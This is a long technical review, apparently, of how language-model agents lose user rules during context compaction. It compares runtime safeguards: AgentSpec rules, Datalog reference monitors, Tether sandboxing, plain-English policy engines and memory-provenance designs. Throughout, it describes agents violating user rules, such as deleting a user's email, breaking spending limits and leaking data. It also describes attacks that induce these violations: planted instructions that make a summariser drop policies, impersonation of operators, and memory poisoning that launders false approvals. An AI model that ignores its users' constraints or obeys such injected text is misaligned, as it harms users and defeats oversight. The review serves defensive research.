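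For a wider evaluation, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 side constraints and inserted each into long histories of chat, tool use and web research. On average, the compactors kept 17 percent of them. Results varied widely even for a single model. With OpenClaw's prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98 percent in research histories but about 7 percent in chats. The chats were a severe test because each combined more than a hundred separate conversations. But no compactor kept more than 29 percent of another 126 constraints, which software developers had written in real bug reports and feature requests.

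Rules stated later in the conversation were much more likely to survive compaction. When gpt-oss-120b summarised tool-use histories with OpenClaw's prompt, it kept 36 percent of rules from the user's first message, 57 percent from the middle and 80 percent from the last message before compaction. Introducing a rule as "an important constraint" also helped, raising retention from 24 to 38 percent in one comparison. People tend to state their conditions at the start of a job, where compaction is most likely to drop them.

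### Rules that are lost and rules that are ignored

An agent may break a rule because a summary left it out, or because the model gave too little weight to a rule that was still present. These failures need different remedies, since preserving the rule's text doesn't help in the second case.

Wang and colleagues' data allow a rough separation. They measured how often gpt-oss-120b complied with six constraints whose violation is easy to see in an agent's behaviour. In one version of the test, the model chose between two answers, and in the other it wrote its own reply or tool call.

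| What the model received | Complied, two choices | Complied, free response |
|---|---|---|
| Full history without the rule | 43% | 28% |
| Full history with the rule | 66% | 73% |
| Summary of the history with the rule | 49% | 32% |
| Summary, with the rule added at the end | 97% | 100% |

The free responses are closer to what an agent does. In those responses, compliance was 26 points lower when the rule lay somewhere in a long history than when it came last, after a short summary. Compaction lowered compliance by a further 42 points. When the model had only two choices, the first gap was 31 points and the second was 17. Both problems are large, and which is larger depends on the test. A short summary can also make a surviving rule easier to notice, and compaction helped one other model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. That model complied 60 percent of the time when given a summary and 46 percent when given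 the full history, which was about as often as without the rule (45 percent).

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, argues more strongly that deletion is the cause. In Chen's benchmark, an assistant receives a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. It then works through a series of harmless tasks, the program compacts the history, and the user asks for something the rule forbids. An automated check of the assistant's final tool call, for instance of the recipient's address, determines whether it broke the rule. Chen ran nine tasks three times on each of seven models under several conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes.

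No model broke the rule while the full history containing it remained in context. After compaction, the models broke it in 30 percent of episodes, ranging from none for GLM-5.1 to 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Five of the tasks used company-specific rules, such as a spending limit of $100, and the models broke these in 50 percent of episodes. The other four concerned things that models often refuse to do anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number, and the models broke these rules in 6 percent of episodes. A company's own rules are therefore the most exposed, because the model's training does not lead it to follow them once they disappear from context.

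To test whether models broke the rule because the summary had dropped it or because they overlooked it, Chen edited the summaries by hand. GLM-5.1 obeyed the rule every time in an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60 percent of the time when the summary omitted it, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. Chen also had models work from one another's summaries. GLM-5.1 broke rules 7 percent of the time with its own summaries and 53 percent with DeepSeek's, while DeepSeek broke them 93 percent of the time with its own and 13 percent with GLM-5.1's.

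These tests show that removing a rule is enough to cause violations. Inattention may still matter in longer histories, since the tests used only 5,900 tokens, compared with the 100,000 that Wang and colleagues used. Chen cites concurrent work by Gamage, who also found that prohibitions weaken as conversations grow but attributed this to diluted attention. Chen's claim that the summariser, rather than the agent, "drives" the failure is a little too strong, because with DeepSeek as the summariser, violations ranged from 33 to 93 percent depending on which model then acted.

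An outsider can also cause the deletion deliberately. In a further experiment, Chen planted an instruction in a document for the summariser to leave out policy notes to save space. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had completely resisted a simpler version of the attack, then broke the rules in 65 percent of episodes. The attack only has to get a true rule removed from the agent's memory, without adding a false fact as ordinary memory poisoning does. An agent that reads an inbox is an easy target, since anyone can send it an email.

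### Pinning the rule

Chen's remedy is constraint pinning. The program around the agent copies each rule into a separate buffer that compaction does not touch. After every compaction, it inserts the rules word for word into the new context and checks that the context still contains them. A pinned rule took about 47 tokens. With pinning, violations fell to zero for all seven models, both after ordinary compaction and under the two basic attacks. Pinning did not make the agents overcautious, since they completed 99 percent of permitted requests, against 90 percent when the rule was only in the history.

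Where the program reinserts a rule matters as much as where it stores the rule. Violations did not rise when Chen put the rule in the system message, a block of standing instructions that many programs leave out of compaction. They rose by 45 points when the rule arrived as an entry from the agent's memory. The rule OpenClaw wrote into its memory file after Yue's complaint would survive on disk, but it could protect her next inbox only if the program reloaded it after each compaction. The agent could also edit the file.

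Pinning requires someone to have identified the rules. Those in Chen's benchmark were known in advance, but Yue's was half a sentence in a chat message. To address this, Wang and colleagues use a small language model, called an extractor, to read each user message and add any lasting constraint to a list. The program then appends this list to every summary. The extractor captured between 90 and 95 percent of constraints, depending on the setting. It did worst on constraints about actions, such as Yue's, and missed about 17 percent of those in chats.

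Even a correctly pinned rule is only text that the model reads. Chen found violations in 17 percent of episodes when a message impersonated the operator and announced that a new policy superseded the pinned ones. Labelling the pinned rule as one that no conversation could override reduced this to 10 percent. Chen concludes that a model cannot reliably tell a real operator from an impostor when both reach it as text. The 13 deletions in the inbox experiment happened without any attacker. The researchers repeated the rule only once, and the session could then run for tens of thousands of tokens more. Pinning the rule after each compaction would not prevent the model from drifting away from it before the next one.

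### What a check outside the model would change

An action gate does not depend on the model remembering or following an instruction. Neither study tested one, so the argument for it here rests on how it works. In the inbox experiment, the scripted user never approved a deletion, so a deletion tool that refused every call without the user's approval would have prevented all of the deletions, including those in the 13 sessions where the agent had been reminded. Yue also finally stopped her agent from outside the model, by killing its processes.

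Yue's agent, however, was deleting mail through terminal commands, so a gate on a tool named "delete email" would have missed the deletions. A mail login that let the agent read messages but not delete them would have been safer. The approval must also come through a channel the agent can't write to. Otherwise, the agent that composed its own approval could have passed the gate too.

Someone still has to write the rules that a gate enforces. Yue could have written hers as a general setting that holds every deletion for approval, so no extractor would have had to find it in her messages. That setting would have interrupted her more often, though one approval could cover a whole list of suggestions. Several of Chen's company rules are just as simple to enforce. The program that graded the episodes detected a forbidden recipient or an excessive purchase from the tool call alone, and the same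 test could run before the call instead of after it.

Other rules involve no separate action that a gate could block. Wang and colleagues' constraints, for example, include restating the user's question before answering and citing primary sources, both of which govern how the model writes its reply. A program could inspect the finished text, but judging whether a source is primary may take another language model, which can also make mistakes. For such rules, keeping the instruction in the model's context may be the best protection available.

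Enforcement outside the model is therefore most justified for actions that a program can recognise and that are hard to undo. Pinning the instruction is still useful for these actions, because an agent that has lost it would keep proposing deletions, and a gate that escalates each one would soon fill Yue's phone with requests.

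## Rules that stop an action before it runs: AgentSpec and the Datalog reference monitor

An action gate can enforce only conditions written in a form it can check. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a small language for writing them. A typical AgentSpec rule examines one proposed action at a time, which would be enough to hold every email deletion for approval. But steps that are harmless individually can cause harm together, so later systems track where the information behind an action came from.

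### The parts of an AgentSpec rule

The paper's first example is a rule that asks the user to confirm any bank transfer to someone outside the family. A rule for the purchasing assistant could follow the same pattern:

```
rule @inspect_payment
trigger Payment
check !is_approved_supplier
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule. It can be an action the agent is about to take, a change in its surroundings or the end of its task. The check consists of predicates, which are functions that return true or false. Here the only predicate tests whether the payee is on the finance department's list, and the exclamation mark means "not". AgentSpec intervenes if every predicate in the check is true.

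Formally, a rule is a triple (*η*, *P*, *E*) of a triggering event, a set of predicates and a sequence of enforcement functions. When *η* occurs, the agent violates the rule if *p*(*u*, *τ*) is true for every *p* in *P*. Here *u* is the user's instruction and *τ* is the agent's trajectory, the sequence of its states and actions so far. The language has four kinds of enforcement:

- `stop` ends the task instead of running the action.
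- `user_inspection` asks the user, who either lets the action run or ends the task.
- `invoke_action` runs an action that the rule's author chose in advance, such as slowing a car down.
- `llm_self_examine` informs the agent's language model of the violation and asks it for a corrective action.

Self-examination gives the weakest protection, because the model that proposed the bad action also chooses the replacement action. In the case of the supplier's invoice, the assistant would be checking whether its own note was right.

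AgentSpec is built on LangChain, a widely used framework for language-model agents. It intercepts the agent's loop before each action, after each result and at the end of the task. People who don't program can read the rule above, but somebody has to write the Python function that does the `is_approved_supplier` lookup.

### What the rules caught in 2025

To test the rules on code, the researchers gave an agent 750 risky instructions from RedCode-Exec, a dataset with 30 instructions in each of 25 categories. The agent tried to run code for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79 percent. The paper claims "over 90%", which fits its data only without two categories where the agent's code lacked the flaw the instruction had asked for. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs as a user would, and let the 17 percent they found harmless run.

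They had written the rules from the dataset's descriptions of the risks, so the test shows that the language can express such rules, but it shows much less about dangers that nobody has described in advance. The test also included no ordinary programming tasks, so it doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt normal work.

The robot test did include safe tasks, because it used SafeAgentBench, which pairs hazardous instructions, such as pouring a mug of water onto a laptop, with safe ones, such as pouring it onto a houseplant. Without rules, the agent carried out 79 percent of the hazardous tasks in the worst of the ten categories. With 12 rules, it carried out none in any category, and its success on safe tasks fell from 59 to 54 percent. In eight traffic scenarios on the driving software Apollo, six rules kept the car within the law every time. Evaluating the predicates took one to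 three milliseconds, while an average agent run took 10 to 25 seconds.

OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, also wrote rules from a few samples. Its rules caught 87 percent of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight traffic scenarios. For the robot, the paper reports 96 percent precision and 71 percent recall. If those figures are right, nearly everything the rules stopped was hazardous, but they missed 29 percent of the hazards. However, the paper elsewhere describes the 96 percent as the share of hazards caught, which contradicts the recall figure. Some of o1's rules were too narrow, protecting only the configuration files named in its examples, and others were too broad, such as one that banned all pouring, even to water plants.

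These results come from the agents and models of early 2025. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) surveys later work. The AgentSpec group later built ProbGuard, which tries to predict violations. In August 2026, Amazon introduced Dogwood, which checks rules against the history of an agent's tool calls. In October it added Strands Box, a sandbox that applies those rules to commands and network traffic.

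### Harm that builds up over several steps

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user asks it to summarize a document from an outside vendor. The document contains a planted instruction to send internal data to a stranger. The agent reads the document, opens a confidential file and prepares an email to the stranger. Its job may require it to read vendor documents, open confidential files and write to people outside the company, so none of these steps is wrong in itself.

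A rule that looks only at the email can check only its address and text. It could forbid all external email, but that would also block legitimate messages. AgentSpec's predicates can receive the whole trajectory, so a programmer could write one that searches it for earlier reads. However, a trajectory is a single sequence, so it shows which events came before the email but not which of them the email depends on. When several agents work at once, many of the earlier events are unrelated to the email.

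Taint tracking, an older technique from computer security, addresses this problem. It marks data from an untrusted source as tainted and passes the mark on to everything derived from those data. Information-flow control is the broader practice of labelling data and restricting where they may go.

Palumbo and colleagues' system, FORGE (also known as PCAS), tracks taint through a dependency graph. Every message, tool call and tool result is a node, and an edge from one event to a later one means the first may have influenced the second. A tool's result depends on the call that produced it. A message from the language model depends on everything in the model's context, because FORGE treats the model as a black box and can't determine which parts influenced the message. The graph therefore tends to contain too many edges rather than too few.

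The policy is a set of rules in Datalog, a logic language developed for querying databases. The rule `A :- B, C.` means that A holds if both B and C hold. When the agent proposes an action, FORGE suspends it, waits until the graph includes everything the action depends on, and derives all the facts that follow from the rules. If `Deny` is among them, FORGE blocks the action and sends the agent an explanation. If it derives `Allow` but not `Deny`, the action runs, and if it derives neither, a default setting applies. Datalog suits this use because its evaluation always finishes on a finite set of facts and gives a single answer.

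### The supplier payment as a derivation

In FORGE's notation, a simple policy for the purchasing assistant might forbid any payment that untrusted content has influenced:

```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
Deny(a)    :- Payment(a), Tainted(a).
```

When the assistant prepares the transfer, the monitor would need these facts:

```
UntrustedInput(page).
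DependsOn(note, page).
DependsOn(recall, note).
DependsOn(pay, recall).
Payment(pay).
```

Here `page` is the supplier's web page, `note` is the memory that the assistant stored, `recall` is its retrieval six weeks later, and `pay` is the proposed transfer. The derivation runs as follows:

1. The page is untrusted input, so it is tainted.
2. The note depends on the page, so the note is tainted.
3. The retrieval depends on the note, so it is tainted too.
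4. The transfer depends on the retrieval, so it is tainted. It is also a payment, so `Deny(pay)` follows and the monitor blocks it.

The assistant's summary had restated the supplier's claim as fact, but this does not affect the derivation, which never uses the note's wording.

The third step needs a link between two sessions. FORGE records an edge only for operations its instrumentation covers, so someone would have to connect each memory retrieval to the write that stored the memory. Otherwise the note would enter the second session as a clean tool result. Another way to preserve the warning would be to store an authority label with the memory.

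The policy is also too strict to use. The employee has forwarded an invoice, and invoices come from outside the company, so every invoice payment depends on untrusted input, including payments to honest suppliers. A workable rule would check the payee instead:

```
Deny(a) :- Payment(a), Payee(a, p), not Approved(p).
```

The `Approved` facts would come only from the finance department's list. Datalog treats anything it can't derive as false, so if the list failed to load, this rule would stop every payment. Under the taint rules, a missing fact can instead let an action through, because a page that nobody has marked as untrusted counts as safe.

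A check against a list needs no graph, and AgentSpec could do it as well. The graph becomes useful when permission depends on something that happened earlier, such as an approval. In one of Palumbo and colleagues' tests, an agent may query a US drug-label database only if its own history contains a supervisor's approval. Surplus edges in the graph can only cause more blocking when a rule checks for taint, but they can let actions through when a rule requires an approval. Palumbo and colleagues call these edges "conservative", which is accurate only in the first case. For example, if a director approves one purchase, every later payment in that conversation depends on the approval, and a careless rule would accept it for all of them. The drug-label policy limits this risk by requiring a new approval for each agent session.

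### What the monitor costs in completed tasks

In the first experiment, an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini received a vendor document with a planted instruction, disguised as a compliance audit, to send out top-secret files. A prompt that told the agent not to leak data failed in all five trials. Three configurations of FORGE prevented every leak and still let the agent send an ordinary internal report. Five trials are few, but they show the mechanism working where the prompt failed. In the drug-label test, agents without the monitor made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials. With it, they made none and answered just as accurately, though the average trial took 67 seconds instead of 59 because blocked agents had to ask for approval and try again.

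Blocking can also help an agent do its job. On τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, the researchers translated an airline's and a retailer's rules into Datalog. An agent that tried to cancel an ineligible booking, for instance, could read the explanation for the block and correct itself. Average success rose from 74.7 to 81.5 percent on the airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent on the retail tasks. Results varied by model. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 improved by 14.5 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview lost 1.5.

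The monitor had much greater drawbacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the results of an agent's tools. Palumbo and colleagues ran 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks five times for each defence, using an agent based on GPT-4o. In the runs below, the program also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
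|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model picks the permitted tools in advance | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with the policy from FIDES | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE with its own provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The policy from FIDES, an earlier system, forbids any consequential action once untrusted content has entered the agent's context. Like the payment rule above, it is too strict, and the agent finished only a third of its tasks under it. FORGE's policy instead checks, for each action, whether the user asked for its effect and whether its target came from an acceptable source. This nearly doubled the number of completed tasks with almost the same security, but the completion rate was still 21 points lower than with no monitor.

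These figures cover only FIDES's policy applied to an ordinary agent. The full system also has a planner that can hide tool results from the model and reveal them selectively, so reading one web page need not taint everything that follows.

CaMeL, another design, separates the plan from the data. One model writes a plan from the user's request, and the program carries it out. A second model processes untrusted text, which cannot change which steps come next. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which favours a competing design, reports new runs of CaMeL. With its policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but suffered a "utility collapse". Without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. The separation also failed in two trials where the user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The agent's plan became a loop that carried out whatever the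 file contained.

A user who asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice wants a document from outside the company to determine the amount and the account. CaMeL's designers exclude such payments from the attacks it is meant to stop, and *The LLMbda Calculus* treats them as a limit of information-flow defences in general. Labels can establish that the account number came from the supplier, but not whether the company owes the supplier money.

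Some of the lost tasks fail because an action collects labels from inputs that had no effect on it, which *Sightline* (2026) calls "label creep". Its remedy is to estimate which inputs affected a call and drop the labels from the rest. Under a policy like that of FIDES, this remedy let through none of 34 attack calls. But the estimate replaces the cautious assumption that everything in the context mattered, so a wrong estimate could remove the label that would have blocked an attack.

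Tracking information can also cost money. *SPIDES* (2026), a defence for browser agents, uses an additional model to handle untrusted content. It raised the estimated price of a task from $0.17–$0.66 to $0.37–$1.42, depending on the agent's model.

### Commands that hide what they do

FORGE intercepts tool calls and the common ways of making web requests, but it guarantees nothing about actions taken by other means. The agent in Yue's inbox was typing terminal commands, and the text of a command may reveal little about its effects. For example, a Python script can read any number of files and contact any server, but the command that starts it contains only the script's name.

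Tether, a system by Sistla and colleagues, runs a command in isolation to find out what it does. The command works on a disposable layer over the file system while Tether records its calls to the operating system and holds its network requests at a proxy. From this record, Tether infers a list of abstract actions, such as reading, copying or uploading a file. If the policy permits every action, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

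Every file has a security label, and Tether updates the labels as the agent works. Writing *T* for the label of the agent's context, *σ*(*r*) for the label of file *r*, and *a* ⊔ *b* for the least strict label that covers both *a* and *b*, three of its update rules are:

- reading *r*: *T* becomes *T* ⊔ *σ*(*r*)
- writing to *r*: *σ*(*r*) becomes *σ*(*r*) ⊔ *T*
- copying *s* to *d*: *σ*(*d*) becomes *σ*(*s*) ⊔ *loc*(*d*), where *loc*(*d*) is the label of the destination folder

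Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential server inventory over it, and then repeats the upload. The two upload commands are identical, but the copy changed the report's label to "sensitive", so Tether permits the first upload and blocks the second. Copying leaves *T* unchanged because the agent hasn't seen the inventory's contents, and the agent can carry on with other work.

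Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They proved, among other things, that adding a permissive rule never cancels a denial and that a denied action changes no labels. For the policy in their experiments, they proved seven further properties that hold from any starting state and for any sequence of permitted actions. One is that if the agent's context starts without secret data, no file labelled secret ever enters it. A language model helped write these proofs, which is safe because Lean rejects faulty proofs.

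The proofs cover the abstract actions and assume that Tether inferred them correctly from what the command did. They also assume that the operating system's kernel, the tracing tool, the proxy and the labels people initially gave the files are correct. In practice, the inference was the weak point. When the researchers gave an attacking agent ten tasks, such as smuggling out a secret file, 40 percent of its attacks succeeded against an early version. One gap was that the tracing missed hard links, additional names for the same file. After two rounds of repairs, no attack succeeded.

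The main evaluation replayed recorded sessions from two coding-agent benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena, and compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model (here Claude Sonnet 5) reviews each command.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked, of 344 | Harmless sessions blocked, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
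| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

The comparison favours Tether because it includes only sessions whose actions Tether can model, and because the researchers had refined the policy by running it on benchmark sessions. By the researchers' count, 28 percent of the sessions in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22 percent of those in LinuxArena require a judgement about content that no formal monitor could make. For example, an agent that plants a flaw in a file it has permission to edit breaks no rule about where data may flow. Even so, Auto Mode's results show how a model can fail when given an explicit policy. It was inconsistent about servers missing from the policy's list of permitted ones, and its verdict on the same session could change between runs.

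### Google's rules in plain English

Google Cloud sells a service it calls semantic governance, which is designed to rely on a language model's judgement to block tool calls before they run. An administrator writes constraints in ordinary English, for example that an agent may not process refunds above $75, and Google doesn't translate them into code. When the agent's model proposes a tool call, a gateway intercepts the call and sends it, with the constraints and the conversation so far, to a policy engine that Google manages. A language model in the engine checks whether the call fits what the user asked for and whether it complies with the constraints. If the call fails either check, the gateway removes it and returns a message explaining why.

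The test of the user's intent can catch problems that no rule-writer foresaw. If someone asks for a summary of their calendar and a planted instruction leads the agent to send an email, the test can catch the mismatch without a specific rule about calendars. This is close to the judgement about content that Tether lacks. The test also makes a policy quick to change, since an administrator can edit a sentence without redeploying the agent.

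The purchasing assistant would be a harder case. Suppose the constraint is "Pay only suppliers that the finance department has approved". The employee did ask for the payment, so the call fits the request. The engine has only the conversation to check the constraint against, and that includes the note from memory that lists the supplier as approved by the company. Unless the conversation also includes the finance department's list, the engine could wrongly allow the payment even if it reads carefully. Google presents the service as an addition to access controls, not a replacement for them. Here, the access control would have to be the payment service's own list of payees.

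Google Cloud's overview gives no error rates. The Auto Mode results are for a different product, so they are only indirect evidence. They still suggest using code to enforce fixed limits, such as the $75 one, and using a model's judgement only for questions such as whether an action matches what the user meant.

A Datalog policy also depends on a model if one of its facts comes from a classifier. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, give an example in which a policy forbids sending a company's private information to an outside service. A classifier gives one message a 0.45 probability of containing such information and another message 0.25. FORGE needs a yes or no for each, and with a cut-off of 0.5 both become "no", so the action runs. But the probability that at least one of them is sensitive would be above the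 cut-off if the classifier's errors were independent (1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 0.59), and it could be as high as 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70.

Their method keeps the probabilities and calculates an upper limit on the risk of the whole action that holds however the errors are related. It assumes that an attacker can't influence how often the classifier is wrong. That is a strong assumption for an agent that reads messages from strangers, who can choose their words to mislead it.

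### Who writes the policy, and what happens when it is wrong

Each system needs somebody to write its rules, and each gives up something in return for the control it offers.

| System | Who writes the policy | When no rule applies | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Users or developers, with predicates in Python | The action runs | A record of what influenced an action |
| FORGE | Someone who knows Datalog, or a model that translates from English | The deployer's default | Completed tasks, when the policy tracks untrusted content |
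| Tether | In the tests, researchers with a model's help | The test policy allows the action | Judgement about content |
| Google's semantic governance | Administrators, in English | The engine still compares the action with the user's request, unless an administrator has turned this off | Verdicts that anyone can derive from the written rule |

People tend to notice a policy that is too strict. If the assistant can't pay any invoice, an employee will complain the same day. But no one complains about a missing rule until the harm is done. If the policy permits an unsafe action, FORGE will permit it too, and Palumbo and colleagues exclude this case from their guarantee.

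Having a model translate English into formal rules makes the rules easier to write, but Palumbo and colleagues warn that the model may drop a clause or invent a condition. They recommend checking that every requirement in the English text has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the text. Both checks compare the rules only with the English text, so they can't reveal a requirement missing from that text.

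People can test formal policies before anything goes wrong. Datalog tools can look for rules that contradict each other or never take effect. Tether's users can also state a property, such as "no data reach a blocked server", and have Lean confirm that the policy guarantees it. This matters for a policy like the one in Tether's experiments, which has so many rules (24) and exceptions that a reader can't be confident of having considered every combination. Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, a security system for Linux, took about five years of refinement.

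A person must also supply the property, though it is usually shorter and easier to get right than the policy. Lean can prove that no data will reach any server on the blocklist, but if the administrator forgot to list a server, the proof is still valid and an upload to that server goes through.

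## Limits on what a stored memory may be used for: SAFE-Mem

AgentSpec, FORGE and Tether check actions, but a false memory can also change what an agent tells people. If a colleague asks the purchasing assistant which packaging supplier to use, the assistant may recommend the one that claimed on its web page to have the company's approval. The assistant makes no payment, so no payment rule applies. *SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by labelling every stored claim with its permitted uses. The assistant can then use the supplier's claim to answer one question and ignore it when answering another.

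### How a false claim gets into memory and comes back out

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) sets out what an outsider must achieve to poison an agent's memory. The attacker has to make the agent write to its long-term memory, control what it writes, and have the agent retrieve the entry in a later session, where it affects an answer or an action. The attacker can do all this by controlling something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a document, without access to the memory store.

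Agents can write memories by following an explicit instruction to remember something, following a standing instruction to save whatever seems useful, storing a summary during compaction, or turning a completed task into a reusable skill. Attackers can exploit all of these methods. For example, repeating a claim across several documents makes a summariser more likely to treat it as important.

Dash and colleagues tested attacks on OpenClaw and on Hermes, another agent with persistent memory, both running on gpt-oss-120b. On average, the attacks got the intended content into memory in 34 percent of cases on OpenClaw and 67 percent on Hermes. Once stored, the content affected a later session in 17 percent of cases on OpenClaw and 65 percent on Hermes. One reason for the second gap is that Hermes loads its saved memories into the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves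 them only when the agent runs a search.

Filters designed to detect hidden instructions missed many of these attacks. PromptArmor, the best of the four tested, caught 84 percent of attacks that contained an explicit command or trigger, but only 43 percent of those that did not. In one example without a command, a network guide stated that re-entering login details at a certain web address was standard procedure. The supplier's claim is also an ordinary sentence that would be harmless if it were true, so a filter that reads only the text has little evidence of an attack.

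In an example from Li and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to summarise a review of password managers. A hidden line on the page states that her team has approved a product called LockNest. Three weeks later, she asks which password manager the team should adopt, and the assistant recommends LockNest because of an approval she never gave. Although the page is good evidence of what the review contains, it doesn't show what her team decided. Li and colleagues call it "authority laundering" when a memory acquires authority its source never had.

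### Write and read gates in SSGM

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, by Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), proposes a governance layer called SSGM, which places a gate on each side of the memory store. The write gate compares a proposed memory Δ*M* with a protected set of core facts, *M*core. It rejects the memory if the two contradict each other:

Δ*M* ∧ *M*core ⊨ ⊥

The read gate starts with the *K* stored items most relevant to a request *q* and keeps this subset:

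{ *μ* ∈ Top-*K*(*q*, *M*) : ACL(*μ*, *u*) and *w*(Δ*τ*) ≥ *θ* }

ACL(*μ*, *u*) is true if user *u* may read item *μ*. The function *w* decreases with Δ*τ*, the time since the item's last use, and *θ* is the lowest acceptable freshness. Lam and colleagues also want each item to carry a cryptographic signature proving that it came from a trusted source, but their formula has no term for this.

The supplier's claim could pass both gates. If the core facts include a list of approved suppliers but don't state that the list is complete, a claim that another supplier is approved doesn't contradict them. Six weeks later, the employee is allowed to read the note, and it may still count as fresh. A signature would correctly show that the assistant wrote the note, but not where it got the claim.

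A contradiction check can also reject true information. Lam and colleagues give the example of a user who moves house, where a strict gate would keep the old address because the new one contradicts it. They present SSGM as a set of design principles rather than software, so they have not measured how often either gate would make these mistakes.

### Authority that depends on the source

Two other designs record where a memory came from and use that origin to decide what the memory may justify. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) has each writer sign its entries, and it keeps a graph of which older memories influenced each new one. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1. If a link from an untrusted memory to a new one has a weight above a chosen threshold, the new memory is untrusted too. A gate then refuses sensitive tool calls that rely on it, or asks the user.

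MemLineage can lose track of a source when the weights it uses to estimate influence are too low. A language model can set these weights, and if no link's weight exceeds the threshold, the new memory counts as trusted. In one of Ouyang and Hou's test schedules, the weight falls from 0.9 for the first summary in a chain to about 0.22 for the fifth. A threshold of 0.3 would keep the first four summaries from being trusted, but the fifth would count as trusted.

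In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) presents TMA-NM, which assigns authority to a memory when the agent writes it, instead of estimating influence. The authority depends on the channel the content came through. Content from the user or a trusted tool may justify actions, the agent's own notes may only inform the agent, and outside content has no authority to act. As in taint tracking, anything derived from outside content stays untrusted, even if a trusted tool produced it.

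When the agent proposes a consequential action, TMA-NM checks the value that matters most for security, such as the payee. If an untrusted memory points to that payee, the payment needs confirmation from at least two independent trusted sources, or the user's fresh approval of that exact payment. For the packaging supplier, the two sources could be the finance department's register and the bank. Ten web pages repeating the supplier's claim would not count as confirmation.

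Louck checked a small model of this design, with three memory slots and at most two sessions. Untrusted content did not justify an action without the required confirmation in any of the model's 3,270 reachable states. In tests on eight language models, attacks that disguised the source of a memory succeeded 68 percent of the time against an undefended agent and never against TMA-NM. Every legitimate action with enough confirmation still went through. These results depend on the system identifying each channel correctly and on the confirming sources being independent. When Louck simulated an attacker who controlled two independent sources, 67 percent of attacks succeeded, but requiring a third source stopped them.

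Both designs protect actions, but Louck explicitly leaves biased answers out of scope, so the assistant could still recommend the supplier to a colleague. Withholding every memory that came from outside would be the simplest way to extend the protection to answers, but it would also withhold the supplier's prices.

### Kind, authority and scope

SAFE-Mem instead decides separately for each use of a memory. A language model extracts claims from what the agent reads, and each claim gets three labels. Its kind describes what the claim would commit the agent to if the agent accepted it. The five kinds run from weakest to strongest, shown here with examples for the purchasing assistant:

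| Kind | What it governs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Nothing; it reports what a source stated | The supplier's page lists boxes at 40 cents each |
| Attribute | Answers about a person or thing | The company's warehouse is in Leeds |
| Preference | Choices the agent makes for someone | The company prefers recycled packaging |
| Rule | Every occasion that meets a condition | Get three quotes for any order over $1,000 |
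| Permission | What the agent may do, or whom it may trust | The company has approved this supplier for payment |

A claim's authority is the strongest kind that its source is entitled to establish. It depends on the channel the claim came through, which the software running the agent records, not on the claim's wording. A principal's message can establish anything up to a permission. Statements by other participants in a conversation can establish attributes. A sentence from a web page, email, document or tool result can establish only a description, even if it is written as though it came from the principal.

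Scope is the set of people the authority covers. A statement holds only for the person who made it, whether that is the principal or someone else. This matters most when several people share one memory, a case Li and colleagues test in a separate experiment.

SAFE-Mem calculates how far the agent may rely on a claim *c* from its kind *κ* and its authority *α*:

*λ*(*c*) = min(*κ*(*c*), *α*(*c*))

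The result, *λ*, is the claim's effective level. Taking the minimum means a strongly worded claim from a weak source stays weak. It also limits claims from strong sources. If a user mentions that a colleague likes dark mode, the user's message has the authority to establish anything, but the claim only describes the colleague. The agent can use it to answer a question about the colleague, but not to change the user's own screen.

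When a request *q* arrives, a language model that sees only the request decides what kind of claim an answer needs, *u*(*q*), and whom the request concerns, *t*(*q*). An item *x* with scope *s*(*x*) is admissible if

*λ*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*q*) and (*u*(*q*) = description or *t*(*q*) ∈ *s*(*x*))

The item's level must be at least as high as the level the request needs. Its scope must also cover the person concerned, unless the request only asks for a description. SAFE-Mem applies this test to the whole store before it searches for the most relevant items, so inadmissible items are never considered for the prompt.

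### The supplier's claim under SAFE-Mem

Suppose the purchasing assistant uses SAFE-Mem and treats the company as its only principal. It would handle the supplier's web page as follows:

1. The assistant extracts the claim that the company has approved the supplier for payments. The claim concerns what the assistant may do, so its kind is permission.
2. The claim came from a web page, so its authority is description. The lower of the two is description, and that becomes its effective level.
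3. A colleague asks what the supplier's page contained. This request needs only a description, so SAFE-Mem admits the claim, and the assistant can report that the supplier claims to have the company's approval.
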